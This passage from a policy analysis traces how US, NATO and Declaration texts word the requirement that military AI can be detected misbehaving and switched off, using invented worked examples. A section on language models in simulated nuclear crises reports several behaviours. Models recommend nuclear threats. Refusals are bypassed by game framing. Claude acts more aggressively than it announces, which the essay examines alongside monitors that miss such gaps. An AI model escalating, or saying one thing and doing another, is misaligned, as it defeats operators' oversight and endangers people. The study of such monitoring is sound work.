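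The Department's sentence can be read in two ways. In it, the Department promises to design AI capabilities to fulfil their functions "while possessing the ability" to detect consequences and "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems". If the AI capabilities possess these abilities, the sentence has the same problem as the Board's draft. If the Department possesses them, an institution controls the stop, and it can act through an officer or through a machine it has installed. Shanahan's summary, in the report on PBS, was that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems. That fits the second reading better, but it does not specify who would disengage or deactivate them.

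The difference would matter to an engineer who read the text literally. Suppose a contractor delivers a logistics program that shuts itself down when its forecasts become erratic, but gives the supply officer no way to shut it down. If the ability to shut it down belongs to the program, the contractor has done what the Department asked. If it belongs to the Department, the officer's commander could fairly object that the Department has no way to stop the program.

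### Does silence remove a duty?

The Board's "or" leaves it unclear whether the Board had imposed a duty to provide human stops, and so whether the Department dropped one. On one reading, an automatic stop is enough, just as speaking only French is enough for a job that requires French or German. On the other, every system needs a human stop as well as an automatic one, just as a car park that allows payment by card or cash has to accept both.

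The looser meaning is more likely. Hillis's purpose supports the stricter one, as does the Federal News Network report, which described his off switch as one that could be triggered automatically or manually. But McQuade's statement, made for the project just after the vote, supports the looser one, because a text that is neutral between a human, a program and an AI does not guarantee that a human can stop the system. Schmidt's wording was also a compromise with a member who had asked for that guarantee, and a compromise would be unlikely to grant his request in full and add a further duty.

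On the looser meaning, the deletion changed little, as four versions of the same program illustrate. One has only a button for the operator, one has only an automatic monitor, one has both and one has neither. Only the version with neither fails the Board's clause. The same is true of the Department's clause, unless the AI itself must have the ability to stop. In that case, the version with only a button would also fail, and the Department would have ruled out the simplest kind of off switch, though no official suggested that this was the aim.

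The Department's clause therefore permits both human and automated stops. The deletion probably did not remove a duty to provide a human stop, because the Board's clause had probably not created one. But a test engineer checking a system against the Board's clause would have had to ask whether its stop was human or automated, and would have noticed if no person could use it. The Department's clause does not prompt that question. The deletion also made it harder to argue that a human stop was required, since proponents could no longer point to the word "human".

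Although someone had fought to include the deleted words, their removal is only weak evidence of a wish to change the meaning. Shanahan denied any change of intent, and the lawyers rewrote all five principles at the same time.

Other rules may require human involvement, but they do not fill the gap completely. The report on PBS says that a 2012 directive requires humans to be in control of automated weapons, and notes that it does not address broader uses of AI. This description oversimplifies the rule for weapons, because the directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes those with an operator override as only one type, and so allows for others without one. The directive does not cover a payroll program or a network-defence system.

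The sentence on judgment is a better basis for requiring a human stop. In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board argued that people can exercise judgment over the use of force only if they have options, including the option to "walk back from using force". A commander who cannot halt a system has lost one of those options. But the Department did not include this argument in the principles it adopted.

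### A worked example with two-second moves

Speed is the main argument for automatic stops. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. It concerns network defence because Medin said the Department would face its most complex questions in the cyber domain, where people cannot limit the scope of an action as they can in the physical world.

In a hypothetical case, two hostile states each run an AI system that protects a military network by blocking addresses it classifies as dangerous. The systems react to each other, and each makes one move every two seconds. An operator on one side needs 30 seconds from the start of a fault to notice it and stop the system, which makes 30 ÷ 2 = 15 moves before then. A monitor of the kind Medin described follows a single rule, which is to stop the system if its next move would block more than ten addresses.

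Suppose the system starts blocking friendly addresses and doubles the number at each move, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on. After 15 moves it would have blocked 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 addresses. If the monitor stops it before the fifth move, it will have blocked 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

A slower fault gives the opposite result. If the system wrongly blocks nine addresses at every move, it never breaks the monitor's rule. The operator stops it after 15 moves, when it has blocked 135 addresses. Without an operator, it blocks 270 addresses a minute and 16,200 in the first hour. This illustrates Hillis's argument, because the engineers expected sudden bursts and did not think of a slow, steady fault.

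The monitor can also stop a system that is working correctly. Suppose an enemy attacks from 40 addresses at once. Blocking all 40 is the right response, but it breaks the rule, so the monitor shuts the defence down. Assume that an operator on duty would recognise the mistake and restart the system within 30 seconds, but that a restart would take ten minutes if nobody were watching.

| Invented case | Human stop only | Automatic stop only | Both |
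|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked addresses double at each move | 32,767 blocked | 15 blocked | 15 blocked |
| Nine wrongly blocked addresses at each move | 135 blocked | 16,200 blocked after an hour, and rising | 135 blocked |
| Real attack that breaks the monitor's rule | No interruption | 10 minutes without defence | 30 seconds without defence |

Having both stops is best or joint best for the two faults, but worse than a human stop alone when the alarm is false. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how often it is right. Let a runaway fault cost 100 units more when only the operator can stop it, and let every 30 seconds without defence cost 1 unit. A false stop then costs 20 units if nobody is watching and 1 unit if an operator is. If p is the share of the monitor's stops that are justified, an unwatched monitor is worth having when

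100p > 20(1 − p), which means p > 1/6.

With an operator on duty, the condition is 100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101. The monitor can then be wrong 99 times in 100 and still be worth having, because the operator quickly undoes its mistakes.

This calculation overstates the benefit of the combination. It assumes that the operator always judges correctly in 30 seconds, but someone who has seen 99 false alarms may restart the system without checking the hundredth. It also assumes that the harm from a false stop grows steadily with time. The enemy's system keeps running during the stop, so even a 30-second pause gives it 15 unanswered moves, which may be decisive. If the system were shooting down missiles aimed at a ship, a false stop of 30 seconds could lose the ship.

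An enemy could also cause false stops on purpose. Once it learns that the limit is ten addresses, it can attack from eleven and let the monitor shut down the defence. The predictability that Medin valued in simple rules would help the attacker. The Arms Control Association's proposal has a similar weakness, because an enemy could switch a system off by jamming the link to its operators.

Some of these drawbacks come from making the automatic response a complete stop. The Board's supporting document mentions a milder approach, the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices reach set thresholds. For military systems, it suggested limiting the type or amount of force, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorisation. Suppose the monitor in the example limits the system to ten addresses per move and alerts the operator. The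 runaway fault then blocks 15 addresses in its first four moves and 10 in each of the next 11, for a total of 125 before the operator acts, which is more than 15 but far less than 32,767. In the real attack, the system blocks all 40 hostile addresses in four moves, or eight seconds, and the network never loses its defence completely.

A limit of this kind leaves the system running, so it would count towards avoiding harm, but the operator would still need a way to stop the system. Neither the Board's clause nor the Department's requires both the limit and a way for the operator to stop the system. The Board could have required both kinds of stop by writing "human and automated", but this would have ruled out any AI weapon that its operators cannot reach after launch. Footnote 85 shows that the Board did not want to hold AI to that standard.

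## "Escalatory" behaviour and other triggers

A stop is only useful if an operator or a monitoring program can tell when to use it. In all five versions of the clause, the trigger is "unintended" behaviour. Only the Board gave an example, "escalatory" behaviour, which raises the level of a conflict or widens its scope. The Department removed the example in 2020, along with the phrase "harm or disruption" in the detection clause.

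### What the Board had in mind

The Defense Innovation Board did not define "escalatory", but its supporting document shows that it was worried about interactions between machines, which may go wrong even if each machine works. It wanted the Department to consider the risks of "unintended interactions with adversary systems, such as escalatory dynamics", and footnote 85 mentions "AI on AI adversarial or other 'flash crash' evolution". The Board also recommended that two Pentagon offices invest in research on how AI affects escalation, deterrence and strategic stability.

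The flash crash took place on 6 May 2010, when a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report by two US regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells very quickly, bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few investors wanted to keep the contracts.

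After 13 minutes, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the selling began, the contract had nearly recovered. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to more than 300 other securities, in which over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

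The comparison suits the Board's purpose because the crash did not depend on a malfunction. The selling program followed its instructions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell, although the slower traders they call market makers did not. A monitor watching one high-frequency program for unusual behaviour might therefore have detected nothing wrong. The exchange, which could see the whole market for the contract and had authority over everyone trading in it, halted trading. The program that had started the selling kept running after the halt, until 2:51 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

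The comparison with markets is too optimistic in one respect. Two hostile militaries have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause both sides, and they cannot reverse an attack the way a market can reverse a fall in prices. Each side can stop only its own systems, and it has to do so early.

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, connected the principle with commanders' ability to prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, "especially a potential nuclear crisis". The Defense Innovation Board's pages on governability do not mention nuclear weapons, and the Board wrote in its main document that it was not arguing for AI in the nuclear enterprise. (The February 2023 Declaration later dealt with nuclear decisions in a separate measure.) But deterrence and strategic stability are largely nuclear subjects, and a conventional system can start a crisis between nuclear powers. Klare's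 interpretation emphasises nuclear risk more than the Board did, but it is consistent with the Board's text.

### From "harm or disruption" to "consequences"

The Department's wording widened the detection clause. Suppose a surveillance drone circles close to a border, and the neighbouring state puts its air defences on alert in response. The drone hasn't hurt anyone or disrupted anything, so the Board's wording might not cover the alert, even though footnote 84 gives "harm" a broad meaning. The Department's wording does cover it, because the alert is an unintended consequence. This partly makes up for the removal of "escalatory", but only in the detection clause, since the stopping clause still depends on behaviour.

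The wider term, "consequences", is also less useful as guidance than "harm or disruption" because it leaves engineers to decide which effects matter. Every system has many unintended consequences, and most are harmless. For example, a program that reroutes supply lorries may make a village quieter, and engineers have no reason to detect and avoid that.

The U.S. Department of Defense also removed the word "harm" from the principle on equitable AI, where the Board had referred to bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons", so the word appears nowhere in the five principles the Department adopted. It also dropped "outcomes" from the principle on responsibility. The Board had wanted people to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems, and CNAS had singled out "outcomes" as the most important item. Escalation is an outcome, so the Board's text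 covered it more clearly here too.

These changes probably do not reflect a lack of concern about harm. *The DoD AI Ethical Principles*, on the Pentagon AI office's website, AI.mil, refers to "unintended consequences or harms" and to a moral duty to mitigate the harm. The Board had used both "unintended consequences" and "unintended negative consequences" in its main document, so the lawyers may simply have chosen a familiar phrase. "Unintended negative consequences" would have been better, since it covers the alert on the border and leaves out the quiet village.

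### Did removing "escalatory" matter?

The deletion made no logical difference, because "escalatory or other behavior" covers exactly the same cases as "behavior".

The lawyers were arguably only tidying the sentence, in line with Shanahan's assurance that the Department had kept the Board's intent. Under a common rule of legal interpretation called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words that follow a specific one cover only similar things. A lawyer applying this rule could have read the Board's phrase as covering only escalation and things like it, which would exclude a payroll program that pays the wrong people. Some readers did narrow the phrase. Klare's summary of the final text mentions only "escalatory behavior", and CNAS quoted "unintended escalatory" without "or other". "Escalatory" also fits awkwardly in a principle that covers maintenance and personnel software.

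However, these summaries also show that the word had an effect, because both readers concluded that the clause was about escalation. Engineers would look for a gun that fires by mistake, unprompted, since that is an obvious fault. They are less likely to look for escalation, because it becomes visible only when someone considers both sides together. No other part of the five adopted principles mentions adversaries or escalation. The Board explained its concern about escalation in its supporting document, so an engineer who has only the Department's list would not learn of it.

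The deletion removed useful guidance but did not narrow the principle's scope. The drafting problem was real, but the Department could have solved it by adding "including escalation" after "unintended behavior". That wording would have covered every kind of misbehaviour and still alerted designers to the one they were most likely to miss.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases show what the clauses cover. In the first, a ship's gun turret mistakes a flock of birds for a missile and fires. In the second, two hostile states use AI systems to decide how many aircraft to send on patrol over a disputed strait. Both systems follow their rules, but the patrols keep growing. In the third, a program that advises a commander during a crisis recommends threatening a strike.

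| Case | Detection clause: Board | Detection clause: later versions | Stopping clause: all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun turret fires at birds | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Two patrol systems escalate together | Applies only if the build-up leads to harm or disruption | Applies | Does not apply if "unintended" refers to each system separately |
| Decision aid recommends a threat | Applies only if the advice leads to harm or disruption | Applies if the advice has unintended effects | Applies only if the recommendation was itself unintended, which may be hard to show |

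The turret is the easiest case because nobody meant it to shoot at birds. Shooting at them would still be unintended if tests had shown that one detection in 1,000 would be a false alarm, because the designers would have expected such mistakes without intending them. This makes "unintended" a better trigger than "unanticipated", which the Board used in its main document.

The patrols are a harder case. Suppose each system sends 20% more aircraft than the other side last sent, a rule both governments approved because it keeps them slightly ahead. If one side starts with 10 aircraft, the other sends 12, the first answers with about 14, and the tenth response is about 62. More generally, if one system multiplies the other's last number by *a* and its opponent multiplies by *b*, each full exchange multiplies the size of the patrols by *a* × *b*. The patrols grow if this product is above 1, and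 here it is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

If the opponent's system instead sends 20% fewer aircraft than it faces, the product is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and after ten responses the patrols shrink from 10 aircraft to about eight. The same system that adds 20% is therefore safe against this opponent but dangerous against the previous one. Its designers can't discover this by testing it alone, and they probably don't know the opponent's rule.

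An inspector who applies the stopping clause to one system at a time will find no unintended behaviour, because each system sent 20% more aircraft, as its designers and users wanted. Neither government wanted the combined result of 62 aircraft over the strait, but none of the five stopping clauses covers it. The November 2023 Declaration is even harder to apply, because it presents stopping as a safeguard against failures, and neither system has failed.

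The Board's wording offers the best argument for a wider interpretation. No move is escalatory in isolation, so "unintended escalatory" behaviour could include a move that someone intended if nobody intended the escalation. The Board's phrase "unintended interactions" supports this reading, but it appears in the explanation, not the clause, and a contractor could still reply that the users had approved every increase. The Board's definition of an AI system helps only a little. It includes a "system of systems", so two of the Department's own programs could count as one system, but an enemy's program cannot be part of a "DoD AI system".

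This gap matters less for an ordinary off switch, which works whatever the operator's reason for using it. It matters more for automatic monitors, which need a definition of what to look for, and for the instructions that tell operators when to step in. In the patrol example, one side can end the spiral alone, unlike in the 2010 exchange. If the side that started holds its patrol at 30 aircraft after the sixth response, the other side sends 36 and then has no reason under its rule to send more. A real enemy, however, might take advantage of this restraint.

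The difficulty with the decision aid is deciding whether its behaviour was unintended. Its designers built it to rank options, and a threat is sometimes the right option. The Board recognised a version of this problem when discussing reliability, noting that there "may be no ground truth" against which to check a predictive decision aid's output. It also observed that such systems can make effective recommendations that look unorthodox to people. A surprising recommendation to escalate might therefore be a fault or a good idea. Switching off the program also does not withdraw advice it has already given, so preventing unwanted escalation depends largely on the commander's judgment.

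### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models may still influence the advice that leaders receive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in this advisory role. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation. The researchers varied which country a model was advising and added sentences that changed the framing, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

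The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Across all models, the share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

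Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between countries may be strategically appropriate because their nuclear doctrines differ. They collected no expert answers for comparison, so their results do not show which recommendations were wrong. The same problem arises with the decision aid.

Inconsistency is better evidence of unintended behaviour. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11% its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. The researchers shuffled the options between runs but did not change the situation. Designers could reasonably intend a program to recommend a threat or restraint, but they are unlikely to intend it to switch between them at random.

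Detecting this takes repeated tests. Suppose a decision aid recommends a nuclear threat in one out of ten runs of the same prompt. A tester who runs the prompt *n* times has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of seeing the threat at least once, which is 41% for five runs and reaches 95% only at 29. Testers also have to vary details that should not affect the recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented nations in which only the language of the prompt changes. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike but took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game, so a tester who only asked directly could be falsely reassured.

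Jensen and colleagues used single multiple-choice questions, which cannot show how two systems react to each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, but did not have to follow them.

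Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, the same kind of feedback as in the patrol example.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe one. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice. These accidents resemble the turret's malfunction, and a monitor that looked for mismatches between choices and actions would have caught them. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so both games would have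 been close to all-out war even without the accidents.

Other warning signs were unreliable. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline but in every game with one, so tests without deadlines would have made it look much more cautious than it was. A monitor that compared a model's announcements with its actions would have worked quite well for Claude, whose actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low but were more aggressive than announced in 60% of cases at the highest levels. The same monitor would have failed when GPT-5.2, after 18 turns of relative restraint, announced an expanded nuclear campaign and then chose it.

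These results are a limited guide to military systems because Payne ran only 21 games, the deadlines were specific to each scenario, and the models were playing to win. He argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. Even so, his games show why looking for faults is not enough. A designer would need a monitor that follows both sides' moves over time, and would have to decide in advance how much escalation is too much. Unlike the Department's wording, the Board's gave designers a reason to make that decision.

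## NATO's version: human-machine interaction and "steps, such as" stopping

NATO based its governability principle on the Department's sentence, which no longer contained "human or automated" or "escalatory", and did not restore either. It broadened the principle to cover how allies use AI as well as how they design it, and added a phrase about human-machine interaction. But it loosened the stopping clause by making disengagement or deactivation an example of what an ally might do when a system misbehaves.

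### How the American wording reached NATO

The Department's clause appeared in NATO Review, the alliance's magazine, in November 2020, almost a year before the strategy was published. In an article on AI, the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit wrote that governability might call for the technical ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves. The article attributes such ideas only to "certain national principles", but the wording is the Department's. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence AI in August 2021.

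The official cited governability as a principle that calls for specific design features. Engineers would build and test those features, and what they learned would lead to "more granular and more mature principles". But the strategy's stopping clause is less specific than the paraphrase in the article.

The Pentagon had been promoting its principles among allies. In September 2020 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center held a two-day meeting on military AI ethics for 13 countries (The Diplomat, *Pentagon Hosts Meeting on Ethical Use of Military AI*, 2020). Seven of them, counting the United States, belonged to NATO. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* says the aim was partly to "socialize" the American principles. Heather Roff, who wrote the Board's supporting document, said in the Brookings Institution webinar *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022) that the Board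 had coordinated with allies and wanted a "norm cascade", in which states adopt a rule one after another. She said this was now happening.

NATO had its own reason to want common principles, because its members' forces fight together. General Denis Mercier, then head of the alliance's transformation command, warned in 2018 that legal, ethical and political differences over new technology could "endanger our capacity to operate together". NATO still had no agreed policy on military AI in 2020, according to *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* by Hill, who was NATO's legal adviser until that February. Hill suggested three principles that allies might jointly accept: respect for international law, clear accountability and "the need to keep humans in the loop". The 2021 strategy includes the first two, but its closest equivalent to the third is the much weaker "appropriate human-machine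 interaction".

Little is public about who proposed which words. Michael Street, of NATO's communications and information agency, told the Brookings Institution event that policy staff at headquarters developed the strategy, while his agency kept it within what was technically achievable. Defence ministers agreed to it on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). Only a summary is public, as *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Kaushik, 2021) pointed out a month later.

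The summary mentions Allies, in the plural, that "already have national principles", though only the United States clearly fits. Hill credits France with three principles for military AI, including "sufficient human control", but Stanley-Lockman concluded from the French strategy that France had not strictly defined principles that it could adopt. She also explains that *maîtrise*, the French word behind the strategy's central idea of "controlled AI", here means harnessing and governing a technology, not human control of it. Britain had published no principles by January 2022, when a defence ministry official told the audience at the Brookings event to expect "very significant alignment" with the American and NATO lists.

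*Charting the Way Forward* (Marijan, 2021) surveyed the positions of 15 countries and the European Union just before NATO finished its strategy. Marijan found no single blueprint for responsible military AI and expected the Department's principles to inform much of the allies' discussion. NATO therefore had few alternatives to the American clause as a model.

### From design to use

The Department made a promise about how it would "design and engineer" its AI. Under NATO's principle, applications "will be developed and used according to their intended functions". The added word "used" extends the principle to commanders and operators as well as engineers.

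For example, a NATO disaster exercise in Serbia in 2018 included AI tools that processed aerial images to find victims faster. If a unit later used the same software to find enemy soldiers, the engineers would have done nothing wrong, but the unit would have broken NATO's principle unless its government had first made targeting an intended function. The summary does not specify who decides a system's intended functions, so a government could make that change quickly, but the reliability principle would then require tests for the new use.

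The emphasis on use suits NATO because its members do most of the development themselves, as Stanley-Lockman notes, but it makes the clause slightly weaker. The Department's systems must "fulfill" their intended functions, which means they have to work. NATO's clause requires only that allies develop and use systems in line with those functions, while the reliability principle covers performance.

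NATO also wrote that AI applications "will allow for" the abilities in the clause, whereas the Department wrote of "possessing" them. NATO's wording removes the suggestion that an AI must be able to shut itself down, because a system can allow for an ability that belongs to its operator. The change also affects detection. A payroll program that cannot recognise its own errors could still satisfy NATO's clause by giving a clerk a daily list of unusual payments. Read literally, the Department's clause might require the program to find the errors itself.

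NATO widened the stopping clause slightly by leaving out "deployed". Its clause applies if a prototype drone on a test range heads for a village, while the Department's strictly doesn't, because the drone is not yet in service. The wider scope is consistent with NATO's introductory sentence, which covers "the various stages" of a system's life.

NATO did not restore "escalatory", although Hill had warned that allies might see AI-driven speed as escalatory, or as a way around the political control of the North Atlantic Council, where members decide by consensus. The word would have been particularly useful in an alliance, because one member's system can draw the others into a crisis.

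### What "appropriate human-machine interaction" asks for

Human-machine interaction is any exchange between a person and a system, such as a status display, an alarm, a request for approval or a stop button. NATO probably took the phrase from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, though confirming this would require the strategy's drafts. The NATO Review article named the 11 guiding principles from those talks as another starting point for allies, and one of the 11 concerns human-machine interaction in weapons. NATO later aligned its plan for autonomous systems with the same principles.

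Interaction is a weaker idea than control. A NATO research group described human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, whether to produce a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, builds on that description. The paper, which does not state ministry policy, lists ten kinds of measure that help people keep control, from regulation to operator training. Human-machine interaction comes under only one of them, the design of functions and interfaces.

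They also use six dimensions of control, each of which is a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

A stop button helps with only the second of the six dimensions. If an operator has a button but no time or information, delegates at the UN talks call the human control "nominal". The operator may take the blame for the system's actions without having had a real chance to change them.

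Judgment differs from both interaction and control because it concerns how a person weighs a decision, and it can end before the system starts. A ship's captain who checks for civilian aircraft, considers the threat and then turns on an automatic defence system has exercised judgment. If nobody can then interrupt the system, the captain has no further control over it. A sailor who watches its display but cannot intervene is interacting with the system without controlling it.

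How much interaction is "appropriate" depends heavily on the time available. In an invented example, eight missiles appear 25 kilometres from a ship, flying at 800 metres a second, and will arrive in about 31 seconds. If the ship needs 5 seconds to classify them and must fire at least 10 seconds before they arrive, the crew has 16 seconds to decide, or two seconds per missile. Asking the crew to approve each shot would give them only nominal control. Boardman and McNeish say real-time supervision may not be feasible in, for example, the defence of a single site or ship, and suggest control in advance instead. The captain could set where and when the system may fire and the conditions under which it must abort.

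A payroll program has no such time limit, so appropriate interaction could include a clerk approving every batch. The phrase can therefore require a lot of some systems. It at least obliges an ally to consider what its users need to see and do, and an ally could hardly defend a decision aid that hides its sources from the analyst who relies on it. But the phrase does not require a human to approve an attack or guarantee that a human can stop one, so Danny Hillis's demand for a reliable human off switch remains unmet. Interaction and stopping are separate items in NATO's list, so a system could report to a person and leave all the stopping to a machine.

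NATO's principle has neither a list of things to measure nor values for them. The research group's draft requirements show that a more exact rule would need both. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with a measurable value and test it with users. The ship's designers might enter 16 seconds for choosing a mode and admit that nobody can approve individual shots.

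The vagueness probably made it easier for all 30 members to agree to the strategy, because governments with different views on human control could accept "appropriate" interaction without changing their positions. Germany's coalition agreement called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, France wanted "sufficient" control, and the Department promised only "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Marijan found that most members of the group that met in September 2020 wanted a human operator to direct lethal force but disagreed about how much human involvement that requires.

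The problems come later, in operations. Hill had already warned that states using the same terms might not agree on how to apply them to a specific military system. Suppose two allied ships sail together, and one navy permits automatic fire while the other requires approval for each shot. Both navies can claim to follow NATO's principle, but their commanders still have to settle who defends which part of the sky. Kaushik complained more generally that NATO needed to explain terms such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable".

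### When stopping is the worse choice

The other major change is in the stopping clause, where NATO asked for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems". Other steps are useful in practice because switching a system off can do more harm than its fault. The November 2023 Declaration later used "for example" in a similar way.

In the ship example, the system is on automatic as the eight missiles approach, and it begins to treat a friendly helicopter as a ninth target. The system intercepts 90% of missiles on automatic, but the crew would stop only three of the eight if it had to approve each shot. The ship has no other defence. The crew could also forbid the system to fire into the sector where the helicopter is flying, but one of the missiles is coming from that direction.

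| Response | Missiles expected to get through | Danger to the helicopter from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system on automatic | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | High |
| Forbid fire into the helicopter's sector | 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 | None |
| Revert to manual approval | 5 | Low |
| Switch the system off | 8 | None |

During the attack, switching off is the worst choice for the ship, and it protects the helicopter no better than narrowing the task does. Once the attack is over, switching off is the best choice because it removes the danger and has no drawback. The right response to the same fault therefore depends on what else is happening, which designers cannot know in advance.

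NATO officials were aware that some defences may depend on AI. David van Weel, the alliance's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, gave the example of AI-driven drone swarms attacking a city or its water supply. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought defenders would need AI to counter them, and that governments should not over-regulate before they know they can defend themselves within the rules. He was speaking about regulation in general and did not explain the words "such as".

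Less dramatic systems raise the same problem. A drone that loses power over a town falls on it, so ordering the drone home is safer. Hill identified intelligence and surveillance as one of the most discussed uses of AI in NATO circles. If a program that combines intelligence reports starts to mislabel one type of lorry, analysts can withdraw that label and keep using the rest of the program's output. Switching off the whole program could leave a commander without warning of an attack.

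Lesser steps also have weaknesses. The crew can narrow the ship's task safely only if it has diagnosed the fault correctly. If the system is misidentifying aircraft in every direction, forbidding fire in one sector protects the helicopter but leaves other aircraft in danger. A full stop works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. If the crew can cut the power, it can also work when the software ignores new instructions.

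Reverting to manual control also requires that people still know how to do the job. The French defence ministry's ethics committee made a similar point about autonomous weapons and devices that enhance soldiers. In Stanley-Lockman's summary, humans must remain able to achieve their objectives without assured access to the technology. A crew that has never practised manual defence would probably stop fewer than three of the eight missiles. NATO's clause does not require such practice, although an ally could treat it as part of appropriate interaction.

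These cases support NATO's wording less than they first appear to. The American clause requires only the ability to stop a system, so it would not prevent the captain from narrowing the task. Its terms "disengage" and "deactivate" even cover some of the lesser steps, since reverting to manual deactivates the automatic function and a drone that flies home has disengaged from its mission. The cases show that operators need several options, but they don't justify removing a full stop from those options.

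### A system with no off switch

Read literally, NATO's clause lets an ally field a system that nobody can stop, because "such as" makes stopping an example of a step rather than a minimum requirement. For example, the operators of an uncrewed patrol boat might be able to shrink its search area by radio, but not to make it break off or switch it off. If the boat started to follow fishing vessels, they could still take a step by giving it a smaller area. On this reading, the boat would meet NATO's clause but breach the Department's.

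A defender of NATO's text could reply that the examples limit what counts as a step. Disengagement and deactivation both end the unintended behaviour, so any alternative would have to end it too, and filing an incident report would not be enough. This is the better reading, because otherwise the clause would require almost nothing. But it only partly resolves the case of the boat, since shrinking the area may well keep the boat away from the fishing vessels. The boat would then comply, even though its operators would have nothing else to try if the smaller area did not solve the problem on another day.

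Another defence relies on NATO's other principles. The lawfulness principle includes international humanitarian law, which requires precautions in attack, and a weapon that nobody can call off may not meet that requirement. This protects people from some weapons, but it doesn't cover a logistics program that keeps sending fuel to the wrong base.

The looser wording has one advantage. It allows AI-guided missiles that operators cannot recall, which the Board had not meant to rule out. Under NATO's clause, an ally could respond to a missile that behaved unexpectedly by withdrawing the rest of the stock from service. That would not protect people in the path of the first missile, but it is a sensible response to a fault in a munition that flies for 20 seconds. As with the Board's clause, though, a narrow exception for munitions in flight would have been enough to allow these missiles.

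The wording also affects testing. Van Weel said in December 2021 that principles "need to be verifiable", and NATO planned test centres where allies could check their systems. At the Brookings event, Street said he wanted a rigorous process that would let his team confirm "a tick for all of these" principles. Under the Department's clause, a tester can trigger the stop and see whether the system halts, but under NATO's the tester must first decide which steps are good enough, and the clause gives no standard for that. This question was still open when NATO (2022) set up a review board to help put the principles into practice.

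How much this matters depends on the ally. The United States remains committed to its own 2020 wording, because NATO's principles do not replace existing national commitments. Stanley-Lockman expected several smaller allies to wait for a multilateral text before developing their own approaches. For them, NATO's clause could be the only standard on stopping AI systems, and it is weaker than the US wording. NATO could have written "the ability to take steps, including disengagement or deactivation". That wording would most naturally have required a way to stop the patrol boat, while still allowing its operators to try a smaller search area first.

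## The Political Declaration: from a design requirement to an example of a safeguard

The US State Department's first version of the clause, issued in February 2023, followed the Pentagon's 2020 sentence rather than NATO's looser wording. One reason may be who wrote it. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a University of Pennsylvania profile, says that Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, wrote the Declaration. Steene and Jenks credit a larger group of officials in both departments, along with "allies and partners". *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) describes the February version as essentially a restatement of principles from other US policy documents.

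The February version of the clause called on States to build in a way of stopping their systems. The November version instead gives the ability to respond as an example of a safeguard, and stopping a system as an example of a response.

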